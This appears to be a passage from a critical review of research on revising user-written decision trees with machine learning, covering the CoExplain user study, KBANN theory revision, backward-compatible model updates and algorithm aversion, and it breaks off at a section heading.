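In tests on six datasets of 263 to 20,640 cases each, every setting of the penalty gave more stable predictions than ordinary retraining, and many also gave smaller errors. The best settings probably look a little better than they are, since the researchers compared 120 of them on the same held-out data. But ordinary retraining was not on the Pareto frontier for any dataset. On the largest one, California house prices, several settings kept their advantage through five successive updates. When both weights were large, the penalty eventually reduced accuracy.

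A penalty on change can improve accuracy because a tree fitted to limited data makes random errors. Suppose houses of a certain kind are worth $300,000 on average, but the few sales in a leaf average $320,000. If the old tree predicted $290,000 and α is 1, the new leaf predicts $305,000, which is closer to the true average than either the old prediction or the average of the sales in the leaf.

Blørstad and colleagues did not measure structure, and a tree can keep the same predictions even if all its tests change. Their results therefore support penalizing changes in predictions, but they don't show how penalizing changes in structure would affect accuracy.

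### Why a fitted model is an easy reference

Now suppose the reference in the house-price example is a person's belief that these houses are worth $200,000. With the same penalty, the leaf predicts $260,000, which is off by $40,000, twice the error from using the sales alone. A previous model and a new one are two estimates of the same pattern, so their errors are mostly random and combining them tends to help. But a belief can be wrong by a large amount in one direction, and collecting more sales won't correct the resulting error as long as α stays the same.

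A 30% improvement in stability means that the method removed 30% of the change that ordinary retraining would have made. When two refits of a tree differ although the patients are much the same, the difference is largely an accident of which patients were in the sample. There are usually many near-best trees to choose from, so avoiding an arbitrary switch between them should lose little accuracy. The result doesn't show that a tree can move 30% of the way toward a doctor's tree for the same small loss.

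Bertsimas and colleagues note that a user of the shortest-route method can fix the first model in the sequence, for instance to the one already in production. A hospital could fix it to the doctor's own tree. Every later tree would still have to meet the accuracy limit, so the first step might be long. Measuring that step for different values of α would show how far the doctor has to move for each gain in accuracy. The retraining studies did not try this.

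### Starting from an expert's rules

Researchers in theory revision started from human knowledge. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a program that translates a set of rules into a neural network and then trains the network on examples. CoExplain uses much the same method three decades later. KBANN adds a small random number to every weight before training so that its spare neurons don't stay identical.

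One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. A colleague had written 14 rules from the biological literature, and there were 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters. To be classified as a promoter, a sequence had to match several patterns exactly. None of the 53 promoters did, so the rules classified every sequence as a non-promoter and were right on 50% of them. The second task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. The 23 rules for this task were right on 61% of the examples, mostly by classifying them as non-junctions. They found 40% of one type of junction and 3% of the other.

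After training, the networks were far more accurate than the rules. Towell and Shavlik plot the final error rates without printing them, but they describe how KBANN compared with an ordinary network that had no rules to start from:

| Training data | Error rate of KBANN compared with an ordinary network |
|---|---|
| A small number of examples, either task | About 20 percentage points lower |
| 80 promoter examples | About 4 points lower |
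| About 2,400 splice-junction examples | About 2 points higher |

Rules that were useless as a classifier therefore still contained valuable knowledge. On the promoter task, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. A user's inaccurate tree may likewise use the right attributes and be wrong only in its thresholds.

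The last row of the table is the closest these experiments come to showing what is lost by staying close to an expert's rules. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from learning a very different solution. Their other explanation is that the splice-junction rules contained too little information to help much. If the first explanation is right, an expert's rules should carry less weight as data accumulate, which is not how CoExplain's behaviour penalty works.

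Towell and Shavlik also introduced errors into the promoter rules to see how many KBANN could tolerate. Irrelevant conditions did little harm, and KBANN still beat the ordinary network when one was added for every two original conditions. Missing rules mattered more, and KBANN was sure to keep its lead only when no more than 10% of the rules were gone. Reversed conditions were the most harmful kind of faulty condition, and with 30% of them reversed, KBANN did worse than a network with no rules. A doctor who adds an unnecessary test to her tree is therefore less of a problem than one who has the direction of an effect backwards.

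In another experiment, researchers kept the arrangement of KBANN's network but replaced the weights that came from the rules with random ones. The network lost its advantage over an ordinary one, so the structure taken from the expert's rules didn't improve accuracy without the weights. A decision tree isn't a network, but the result is a reason to doubt that preserving a user's topology will by itself make a model more accurate. The case for preserving it therefore has to rest on how it helps the user.

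How much of the expert's theory survived is harder to establish. Many theory-revision programs were designed to change the theory as little as possible. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Theory Revision Systems* (1993), Wogulis and Pazzani proposed measuring the change by the smallest number of edits to individual conditions that would turn the original rules into the revised ones. They reported this distance, which applies the idea of tree edit distance to rules, alongside accuracy for their own program, Audrey II. Towell and Shavlik give no such count for KBANN.

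*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) turns the trained networks back into rules, so a reader can compare them with the original rules. Its method groups connections of similar strength and writes each group as a condition such as "at least two of these three are true". On new examples, the extracted rules were at least as accurate as the networks. They were also more accurate than the rules produced by EITHER, a program that edits an expert's rules directly and tries to keep its corrections minimal. EITHER also used a weaker learning algorithm, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to minimal change alone.

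The revised promoter rules kept part of the original theory. They still used patterns in the same two regions of the DNA, and they confirmed that the letters named by the expert were important. But they no longer required a perfect match, and several had become weighted sums, such as 3.8 points for each match to one pattern minus a point for each match to another. Towell and Shavlik themselves call the result "somewhat murky". The revision entirely removed a third requirement, which concerned the shape of the DNA and had four rules of its own. EITHER and other programs dropped the same four rules, so the data probably gave those rules little support. A biologist who believed in that requirement would have had to give it up to get the more accurate model.

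## What the CoExplain user study found

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with people, after a smaller study of how people edit decision trees without help. The retraining experiments had not required anyone to use the revised models.

### Editing without help

The 14 students in the smaller study built trees for the income, house-price and heart disease tasks. They worked on a video call for an hour, thinking aloud, and used a simple editor that showed the current tree's accuracy. Most preferred their own logic to the researchers' guideline. One participant followed it for house prices, but only because she already believed that a large living area and a high grade mean a high price. Another reasoned that extra bedrooms could make up for a small living room.

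Participants still wanted accurate trees. After seeing real cases and their outcomes, most revised their trees several times, often without reaching an accuracy that satisfied them. One abandoned her rules after four rounds, and two others restructured theirs late, when small edits had stopped helping. Participants commonly had difficulty with thresholds, and one wanted the tool to supply the normal resting blood pressure. Others felt that their trees were incomplete but didn't know which branch to change. CoExplain's threshold and topology enhancements address these problems.

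### How the main study worked

The main study had 43 participants aged 19 to 30, from 18 different majors at one university. They formed three groups:

- 15 people could read a tree distilled from the AI but not change it (read-only).
- 14 people wrote and edited their own tree, with its accuracy on display (manual editing).
- 14 people could also ask the AI to improve their tree (CoExplain).

Participants did all three tasks, with 20 cases in each. For each case, they guessed what the AI would predict, first with the tree hidden and then with it visible. They then saw the AI's prediction and the true answer. The two editing groups could revise their trees between cases.

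Chen and colleagues gave the participants and the AI knowledge of different populations, to imitate textbook knowledge that doesn't quite fit the cases a practitioner meets. They split the income and heart disease records by gender, and the houses by whether they were more than 50 years old. They used one part of each dataset to derive the guideline, a small tree that every participant read as background knowledge, and the other part to train the AI. The two parts of the heart data differed mainly in how common the disease was. In the housing data, the houses differed a great deal between the two parts, but the share of expensive ones was almost the same.

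The table gives the averages over the three tasks.

| Measure | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |

### The cost in accuracy

On the AI's original data, the manual group's trees were 19.1 points less accurate than the read-only AI. CoExplain recovered 10.1 of those points (53%), but its trees were 3.51 edits further from the guideline than the manual group's. The read-only trees were 10.61 edits further than the manual group's, so CoExplain added 33% of that difference.

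A crude benchmark for this result is a lottery that gives each user the read-only tree with a probability of one third and otherwise lets them keep a hand-edited tree. The average distance from the guideline would be about the same as CoExplain's, and the average accuracy would be about 66%. CoExplain's accuracy was nearly four points higher, so it seems to have done better than a mix of the two kinds of tree would. But the groups were small, and Chen and colleagues did not test this comparison.

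The CoExplain paper describes the system's accuracy as "near-optimal", but "about halfway" would be fairer. It was 9.0 percentage points below the read-only AI's, or about 30 errors per hundred cases instead of 21. The gap was 0.81 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The read-only AI may not have been optimal either, since its network was trained for only five iterations.

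The manual group's 59.8% is also hard to interpret because each task has two possible answers and the paper doesn't report how often the more common one occurs. Always choosing that answer might have done as well.

On the guideline data, the read-only AI did no better than chance, and both editing groups scored more than 20 points higher. But the main effect of condition was not statistically significant. The effect of editing differed significantly between tasks, so the averages don't show that it helps on every task. The analysis also included the number of editing rounds, which had a strong effect of its own. The read-only group couldn't edit, so the analysis may have attributed some of the difference between groups to the number of rounds.

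Which model is better overall depends on the cases it will meet. Suppose a share p of future cases resembles the AI's original data and the rest resemble the guideline data. The expected accuracies are then

read-only: 78.9p + 49.5(1 − p)

CoExplain: 69.9p + 75.7(1 − p)

The read-only AI is more accurate only if p is above about 74%. A hospital that trained its software on men but treats equal numbers of men and women would do better with CoExplain, if these averages held there. It would probably do even better by training the software on both, but the study didn't test such an AI.

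The split also makes the 9-point loss a poor estimate for other settings. Participants learned a rule for one population, and the researchers scored their trees on another. A doctor whose experience covers the same patients as the hospital's records might lose less accuracy by keeping a tree close to her own.

### Distance from whose tree?

The edit distances in the table measure how far trees are from the guideline, which some participants in the smaller study had rejected, and not how far they are from the user's own thinking. The manual group's distance from their own thinking would be zero, because every final tree was the participant's own. For CoExplain, the useful figure would be the number of edits between the tree a participant wrote and their final tree, but Chen and colleagues don't report an average for it. Participants also started from the guideline, so the manual group's 3.13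 edits partly reflect how much of it they kept.

CoExplain's trees were twice as far from the guideline as the manual group's, but slightly more accurate on average on the guideline data. A tree's similarity to the guideline was evidently a poor indicator of how well it suited the population the guideline came from.

The CoExplain study also does not show how accuracy changes as the two similarity penalties get stronger. Participants set the sliders themselves. One set structural similarity to its minimum because "I don't need the AI to stick to my structure". Another set both sliders high to keep an attribute that the AI kept removing. The paper reports neither the settings people chose nor any results for a range of penalty weights. The accuracy of 69.9% and distance of 6.64 edits are therefore averages over an unknown mixture of settings. They show roughly what students got when they chose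 for themselves, but a designer who wants to know how much accuracy would be lost by moving the model one step closer to the user's needs the whole Pareto frontier.

### How well people predicted the AI

The table shows how often participants correctly guessed the AI's prediction.

| Task | Read-only, tree hidden | Read-only, tree shown | Manual, tree hidden | Manual, tree shown | CoExplain, tree hidden | CoExplain, tree shown |
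|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% | 61.9% | 82.5% | 89.6% | 80.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 84.4% | 93.9% |

Both editing groups did far better than the read-only group, with effect sizes from 0.87 to 2.01. These differences easily passed the strict significance threshold that Chen and colleagues set to account for making up to 25 comparisons.

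The manual group's result is close to circular because participants were predicting the output of a rule they had written themselves. "I know the rule well because I created it," one participant said. Even so, people in this group guessed wrong about one time in ten with their own tree on the screen.

The CoExplain group's result is more informative because the AI had revised their trees. If these participants began with rules about as accurate as the manual group's, the revisions must have changed at least a tenth of the predictions on the AI's original data. They still guessed the AI's output about as well as the manual group, whose trees were entirely their own, with no significant difference between the groups. But with 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, such as the gap of almost five points by which the CoExplain group trailed on heart disease with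 the tree hidden.

The read-only group's scores are surprisingly low. Explanation fidelity averaged about 97%, so anyone who followed the displayed tree should have been right nearly every time. But on house prices the group was right only 61.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as when the tree was hidden. Participants must have misread the tree or chosen not to follow it.

One possible reason is that participants didn't believe the AI really used branches they found absurd. One participant objected that the tree gave a low price to houses with more bedrooms, "when logically it should be high". The instructions may have encouraged such doubts, since they warned that the AI could be inaccurate and let participants look at the guideline as well. The read-only trees may also have been harder to read, and the analysis didn't adjust for tree size. The result is good evidence for making models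 familiar if people ignored the tree because its reasoning seemed strange, but if the tree was just too big, it is an argument for smaller trees, whoever writes them.

Chen and colleagues also state that editing led to larger gains once participants could see the tree, but their figures show this only for house prices. On heart disease, seeing the tree raised the read-only group's score by 13.9 points, the manual group's by 3.6 and the CoExplain group's by 9.5. On income, the gains were 10.5, 6.9 and 10.5 points respectively. The editing groups did have less room to improve.

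### Does writing a rule help people understand it?

The paper's explanation is the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. Memory research only partly supports this explanation. In one experiment in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* (Grudzien and Unsworth, 2025), 82 students memorised pairs of words. Half read the second word of each pair, and the other half filled in its missing vowels. Both groups later remembered 56% of the words. The effect appeared when the same people did both tasks. Grudzien and Unsworth cite an earlier analysis that found an effect size of 0.50 in studies with that design and 0.28 in studies that compared separate groups. CoExplain also compared separate groups, and the differences between them were at least three times as large as 0.28.

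*Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* cites a later analysis that found larger effects, between 0.78 and 1.09 depending on the type of memory test. Writing a decision tree is also very different from filling in vowels. But a simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the editing groups had spent minutes working out the rule they were tested on.

The comparison between the two editing groups also fits poorly with the generation effect. If the work of writing produces understanding, people who do less of it should understand less, but the CoExplain group predicted the AI about as well as the manual group despite making about a third fewer edits and spending half as long on them. Perhaps a small amount of writing is enough. Testing this would require a group that studies a tree written by someone else for as long as its author spent on it.

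Participants in the CoExplain study guessed the AI's answers but never gave their own, so the study can't show whether their judgement improved. *Allowing Humans to Interactively Guide Machines Where to Look* (Nguyen, 2024) did measure people's own accuracy. Eighteen users made 1,400 decisions about pictures of birds, and those who could edit which parts of an image the AI relied on were not significantly more accurate than those with fixed explanations. The much larger effects in CoExplain (2026) were on how well people predicted the AI's answers.

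Familiarity may also create unearned confidence. On a scale from −3 to 3, the read-only group rated its understanding of the AI's decisions at 0.31, compared with 1.69 for the manual group and 1.36 for the CoExplain group. One CoExplain user said, "AI's prediction and my prediction are in line. I can trust AI's prediction." But an AI that has learned a user's rule will agree with that user even when the rule is wrong. The manual group rated its understanding highest, yet its AI got four in ten of the original cases wrong.

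### Time, effort and acceptance

CoExplain users finished editing in 3.36 minutes on average, 53% less than the manual group's 7.18 minutes. They also averaged fewer edits (9.00 vs. 14.05) and fewer rounds (1.59 vs. 3.62) than the manual group.

These time savings may be partly due to how the groups were formed. The paper says that participants were randomly assigned to the three groups, but the manual group seems to consist of the 14 people from the smaller study. Participants in both are labelled E1 to E14, and the paper says that the smaller study's prediction results were analysed with those of the main study. CoExplain's design was based on what those 14 people said, so they could hardly have been assigned to use it. If they were the manual group, they edited while thinking aloud, which tends to slow people down, and probably did so months before the others took part. This would affect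 the time saving and the estimate that CoExplain recovered half of the lost accuracy, but not the comparison between CoExplain and the read-only group.

CoExplain users accepted 89.74% of the edits that the AI suggested. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions fitted the users' rules. Users may also have been deferring to the AI, because the interface displayed the accuracy of the user's tree and of the AI's version, and the AI's was usually higher. The participant whose attribute the AI kept removing eventually said, "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Another was puzzled at first that the AI gave so little weight to age, but later concluded that age wasn't a strong factor. In such cases the user has moved toward the AI's view, which is welcome if the AI is right, but here it had learned from only part of the population.

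An acceptance rate also counts every edit equally. If a user accepts nine small threshold changes but rejects the removal of a favourite attribute, the rate is 90% even though the user rejected the only edit that mattered.

For the participant whose income tree rose from 66.02% to 73.77% accuracy, the AI's suggestions added 11.00 points over three rounds, and the participant's own edits between rounds took away 3.25. The participant gave up some of the AI's improvement to have the tree as he or she wanted it. This user was unusually persistent, as participants averaged fewer than two rounds.

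### Editing compared with labelling

A user could also teach an AI by labelling cases one at a time. Chen and colleagues simulated this for heart disease, using the guideline tree to supply the labels and retraining the AI on more and more of them. The AI matched the CoExplain group's average result after training on 148 labelled cases, about a third of the 460 available. Labelling that many would take a person 16.28 minutes at 6.6 seconds each, compared with 3.36 minutes of editing.

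The figure of 6.6 seconds appears to be a mistake. The source cited for it is *Estimating Annotation Cost for Active Learning in a Multi-Annotator Environment* (Arora, Nyberg and Rosé, 2009), in which 20 students and instructors classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported each verdict. They took an average of 165 seconds per review. Each person had 25 reviews, and 165 divided by 25 is 6.6, so somebody seems to have divided the average time per review by the number of reviews. At 165 seconds each, 148 labels would take nearly seven hours.

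Neither figure suits the task, because judging a patient from four numbers is much quicker than reading a film review. But editing with CoExplain, which took 3.36 minutes, would still be faster than labelling unless each label took less than 1.4 seconds.

A more serious problem is that the simulated labels came from a tree that already existed. Anyone who has the guideline tree can have a computer label all 460 cases at once. Labelling by hand is useful when people can judge a case but can't write down the rules they use, and the simulation did not cover this situation. The 3.36 minutes also exclude the time participants spent reading the guideline and learning to use the editor.

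### Students and small trees

A participant could plausibly remember most of a tree with no more than 16 leaves, which helps to explain the high scores when the tree was hidden. With 40 attributes instead of four or five, even a tree that began as the user's own might be hard to predict after a few rounds of revision. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing large models into parts that people could edit separately, but they haven't tested this with users.

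The small trees also limit what the study can show about explanation fidelity. Across 350 trials, fidelity had almost no relation to how accurate the edited models were or how close they came to the guideline. But fidelity was almost always high, so the study couldn't show what happens when the tree on the screen misrepresents the network more often. For house prices, accuracy was lower when fidelity was higher. The researchers guess that the more faithful trees were larger and that people put less effort into editing them.

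The study was about lay users, although several participants had medical backgrounds. Experts might lose less accuracy by keeping their own rules, because those rules should be better. They might also be harder to satisfy. One participant who knew the property market dismissed the AI's tree for house prices as "way too simple", and another said they trusted their own judgement on house prices but welcomed help in less familiar areas. If experts behave the same way, they will accept far fewer than nine in ten suggestions.

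## Experiments on whether familiar models help people

CoExplain's participants could predict a model built from their own rules, but the study didn't test whether this helped them make decisions. Someone who uses a model as an adviser has to know when to follow it or overrule it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied how changing the model affects that knowledge.

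In one example, a doctor uses software that is 95% accurate at predicting which discharged patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She still trusts it for them, so some of her decisions get worse even though the software is more accurate overall. Her mental model is of where the software errs, not of why patients fall ill again.

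### New errors and corrected errors

Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its compatibility score:

score = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Unlike prediction similarity, the compatibility score doesn't fall when the new model corrects a mistake. Suppose the doctor's tree is right about 80 of 100 patients and a revision changes ten predictions. Prediction similarity is 90% whether the changes are corrections or new errors. The compatibility score is 100% if all ten are corrections and 87.5% if all ten are new errors.

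An update can score high and still make many errors on one group of patients. In the readmission example, the new model is wrong about only 2% of patients, so it keeps at least 93 of every 95 correct answers and scores at least 97.9%. But if elderly patients are a tenth of the total, one in five predictions about them is now wrong. Bansal and colleagues also define local compatibility, which requires an update to make no new errors in the cases where a particular user trusts the model. Local compatibility is what matters to this doctor, but a developer with thousands of users rarely knows when each of them trusts the software.

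### The game with Marvin

To test whether new errors hurt, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled box-like objects as defective or not. Players could see an object's shape, colour and size but not its contents, and the correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task alone. Players could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. In each round, they either accepted Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or chose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

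Marvin was 80% accurate at first, so a player who always accepted would break even (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). After 75 of the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, Marvin kept making errors on the same kind of object. For a second group, it made errors on only some of those objects, such as small blue squares. For a third, it made some errors on objects that it had previously got right.

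The compatible update improved the team's results. Players whose Marvin made new errors did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

The payoffs show how this can happen. A player who knows exactly where Marvin errs earns 3.2 cents a round before the update. If all the errors then move to objects she trusts and she keeps her old habits, she accepts Marvin's answer on 80 of every 100 objects. Marvin is right on 65 of those and wrong on 15, so her earnings fall to 0.2 cents a round. She would now earn more, 1 cent, by ignoring what she learned and accepting every answer. If the errors had stayed inside the old region, she would still earn 3.2 cents and could reach 3.4 by learning the new boundary.

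The players adapted, and their results levelled off again after the disruption. Errors in the game carried heavy penalties, to imitate high-stakes work. The harm from an incompatible update therefore depends on how long people have to relearn before the next one and on how serious a mistake is.

Players also couldn't read Marvin's rule. A doctor with a seven-node tree could see what had changed, or get a list of the conditions under which the old and new trees disagree. Bansal and colleagues doubt that explaining updates to users is generally practical, because developers release them often and a single update may change a great deal. That objection is much weaker for a small tree. The game is good evidence that hidden changes hurt people who have learned a model's weaknesses, but only indirect evidence about models that people can read. The retraining experiments of 2025 and 2026 involved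 no users, so they don't settle how changes affect people who can read the model.

### Why imitation did worse

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 cases and another on 5,000 for each of three prediction tasks, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes, and a small neural network.

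| Task | Kind of model | AUC, old model | AUC, new model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Whether a borrower will default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
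| | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

The 40% is surprisingly low, since the new model made mistakes on 60% of the cases the old model got right. Even if it corrected every old mistake, it could be more accurate only if the old model was right less than 62.5% of the time. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, so it can rise while the share of correct predictions falls. The improvement in AUC from 0.68 to 0.77 therefore doesn't establish that the new model made fewer errors.

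To get more compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues added a penalty they call dissonance. It is the usual prediction loss, counted a second time for the cases the old model got right:

loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

Each of those cases therefore counts 1 + λ times. They compared this with two penalties based on imitation. Plain imitation pulls the new model toward the old model's probabilities on every case, and strict imitation does so only on cases the old model got right.

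The difference affects how a user's tree is revised, because CoExplain's behaviour penalty is a form of plain imitation. With plain imitation, the model departs from the doctor's rule for a group of patients only if the share of cases that contradict it exceeds (1 + λ)/2. With dissonance, the threshold is lower, at (1 + λ)/(2 + λ).

| Weight λ | Contrary cases needed under imitation | Contrary cases needed under dissonance |
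|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| 1 | The rule always wins | 67% |
| 3 | The rule always wins | 80% |

Imitation with a large weight makes the doctor's mistakes permanent. Dissonance never rewards a wrong answer, so enough contrary cases can always outweigh it.

On all three tasks, dissonance gave the best combination of performance and compatibility. Plain imitation did worse partly because it copies the old model's mistakes. Strict imitation ignores those mistakes, but it did poorly because it copies the old model's confidence. If the old model, trained on 200 cases, gave a correct answer a probability of 0.55, strict imitation keeps the new model's probability near 0.55 even when 5,000 cases support 0.9.

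As Bansal and colleagues increased λ, compatibility rose while the performance of logistic regression at first stayed nearly level. Performance then fell more steeply over the second half of the curve, and the loss was large by the time compatibility was complete. Nobody has plotted the same curve for a tree written by a person, whose errors may be more systematic.

A revision system could nevertheless treat the user's tree as the old model and use dissonance in place of imitation. It would then protect the user's correct answers and leave the rest open to correction. This requires true outcomes for the training cases, which CoExplain already needs. Dissonance doesn't preserve the tree's structure, so the system would need a separate penalty for structural changes.

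### Rules that agree with medical knowledge

Experts often judge a model before they have used it long enough to learn where it errs. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) examined what makes a rule acceptable to experts. The task was screening for early dementia with two standard tests, in which patients do things like give the date or repeat an address after a few minutes. Practitioners normally add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold.

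A learning program produced short lists of rules from the individual answers and the patients' age, sex and education. The rules were more accurate than the threshold, but some were bizarre. One list classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and did *not* know the date or the name of a nearby street. The lists averaged 4.65 tests, of which 2.13 pointed in the wrong direction.

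Pazzani and colleagues then barred the program from using any test that counted a wrong answer as a sign of health or a right one as a sign of illness, and restricted its use of age and education in the same way. Over 50 random divisions of the data, average accuracy was 90.7% with the restrictions and 90.6% without. When they reversed every restriction, so that the program could treat greater age only as a sign of health, accuracy was still 88.1%, so it was evidently a poor guide to whether the rules made sense.

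They suggest two reasons why a program picks senseless tests. Few patients remain by the end of a long rule, so a coincidence can look informative. Several tests may also be about equally informative, and the program takes the one with the highest score. In the second case, using a sensible test instead loses almost no information.

Two neurologists rated 16 unrestricted and 16 restricted lists from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow them. The first gave the unrestricted lists an average of 3.25 and the restricted ones 5.56. The second gave them 0.25 and 2.38. Both neurologists' ratings were more strongly related to the number of wrong-way tests (correlations of 0.43 and 0.62) than to the total number of tests (0.21 and 0.02), so they cared more about whether a list made sense than about how short it was.

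The second neurologist's ratings are more informative because the first had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim. The second's ratings improved, but only to 2.38 out of 10, which is still low. One of the restricted lists may show why. It classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they do on the memory questions. A neurologist would find this absurd, even though every test in the list points in the expected direction. Making the tests point in the expected direction removes the worst conflicts with a user's mental model, but it does not reproduce how the user reasons.

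*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, added a second medical dataset and found similar results for accuracy and acceptance. It is the 2001 research that *Falling Rule Lists* cites, placed online later. Vallon and colleagues' 2025 prostate cancer study also found no loss of accuracy. However, all of the experts' ratings concern rules on paper, so they show what experts say they would use, not whether patients would get better diagnoses.

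When clinicians already follow a written protocol, it is a natural reference model. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, treat a model's departures from the protocol as a question of consistency and continuity of care. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' concern, because staff used to a protocol also have expectations that a more accurate model can violate.

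### Control without familiarity

People may also accept a model because they have some say over it, whether or not it reasons as they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. Participants could rely on a statistical model, but the researchers told them truthfully that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

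When participants could not change the model's forecasts, only 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. When they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
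| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The size of the allowance made no detectable difference. Participants didn't use all of it, and those allowed 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average. In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model. Small adjustments could also do little harm to accuracy, since someone who can shift each forecast by only 2 percentiles can't raise the average error by more than 2.

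A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasts as people gain experience. After a round of forecasts, those who had been free to modify the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again.

None of these participants saw the model's rule, so familiarity can't explain their choices. This makes the 2026 CoExplain results harder to interpret, because the editing groups had both a familiar rule and control over it, while the read-only group had neither. An experiment could separate the two by giving some users a locked tree close to their own, and others an unfamiliar tree in which they can move one threshold slightly. If the second group accepted its tree just as readily, a hospital could get doctors to accept a model by letting them adjust it slightly, with very little loss of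 accuracy.

Adjusting a forecast affects one student, though, while changing a threshold in a rule can affect many future patients. It is an open question whether people are equally content with token control over a rule.

### Correcting a model through its explanation

Control is more useful when people can see what they are changing. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a user, Alice, who wants her email program to put a message about hockey from her colleague Bob in her sports folder. If she drags it there, the program may learn to put all of Bob's messages in that folder. It would be more direct to show her the words the program uses to sort messages and let her correct them.

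Their prototype, EluciDebug, did this for messages on topics such as hockey and baseball. It calculated a score for each folder:

score = folder's share of past messages × product of the word probabilities in that folder

Each occurrence of a word in the new message multiplies the product by that word's probability. The screen showed the folder sizes as a bar chart and the words as a cloud, in which the largest words favoured one folder most strongly. If Alice gave "stanley" more weight because hockey teams compete for the Stanley Cup, the classifier used her change to calculate the word's probability. The display always matched the classifier because it showed the classifier directly.

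Kulesza and colleagues compared EluciDebug with a traditional system whose workings were hidden from users. Participants using EluciDebug understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

The two systems differed in what people could see and in what they could edit, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. EluciDebug's users also started with an unfamiliar classifier rather than their own rules. They learned how it worked and then adapted it, which suggests that a model can become familiar through use. The CoExplain study didn't test whether people who started with the machine's tree would have caught up after enough editing.

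Kulesza and colleagues advise that a system should always honour the user's feedback, because people stop giving it when it seems to have no effect. Dissonance and CoExplain's penalties conflict with this principle, since both are meant to let the data outweigh a rule. Kulesza and colleagues also advise making every change easy to undo, since users can make a classifier worse. A revision system could do both by applying the doctor's edit at once, showing her the new accuracy and offering to restore the previous tree.

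### Familiar explanations of unfamiliar models

Another of their principles is that an explanation should be sound, meaning it should not describe the system as simpler than it is. They mention explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree, which is less sound because the tree is a different model. In earlier research they cite, users distrusted the least sound explanations and were less likely to pay attention to them.

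In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that people can't always tell when an explanation is unsound. Explanations that had high fidelity but left out the suspect attributes raised people's trust in an untrustworthy model.

An explanation can have high fidelity and still leave out an attribute the model uses, because fidelity only measures how often their outputs match. Suppose a hospital's neural network rates patients' risk partly by postcode, and blood pressure and cholesterol tend to be higher in the postcodes it rates as risky. A tree that tests only blood pressure and cholesterol might agree with the network on 97% of patients. The other 3% could be the people whose postcode decided their rating. A doctor is less likely to check an explanation the closer it is to her mental model. In this tree she sees the two attributes she expects, so she has no reason to ask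 about a third.

Naveed and colleagues argued in 2026 that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of an output. They have a point, since highlighted words may not help somebody decide whether a review is fake. They therefore did not try to reproduce the classifier's logic.

Participants compared the two kinds of explanation on six reviews, all of which the language model had classified correctly, so the evaluation couldn't show how often people would notice a wrong verdict. A fluent explanation built on the reader's own cues might be just as persuasive when the verdict is wrong. For one item in the understandability score, participants were asked which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. An explanation that was never meant to reproduce the AI's logic could do well on that item by sounding plausible. The highlighted words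 also came from a different classifier, so participants weren't comparing two explanations of the same decision.

### When the displayed rule makes the prediction

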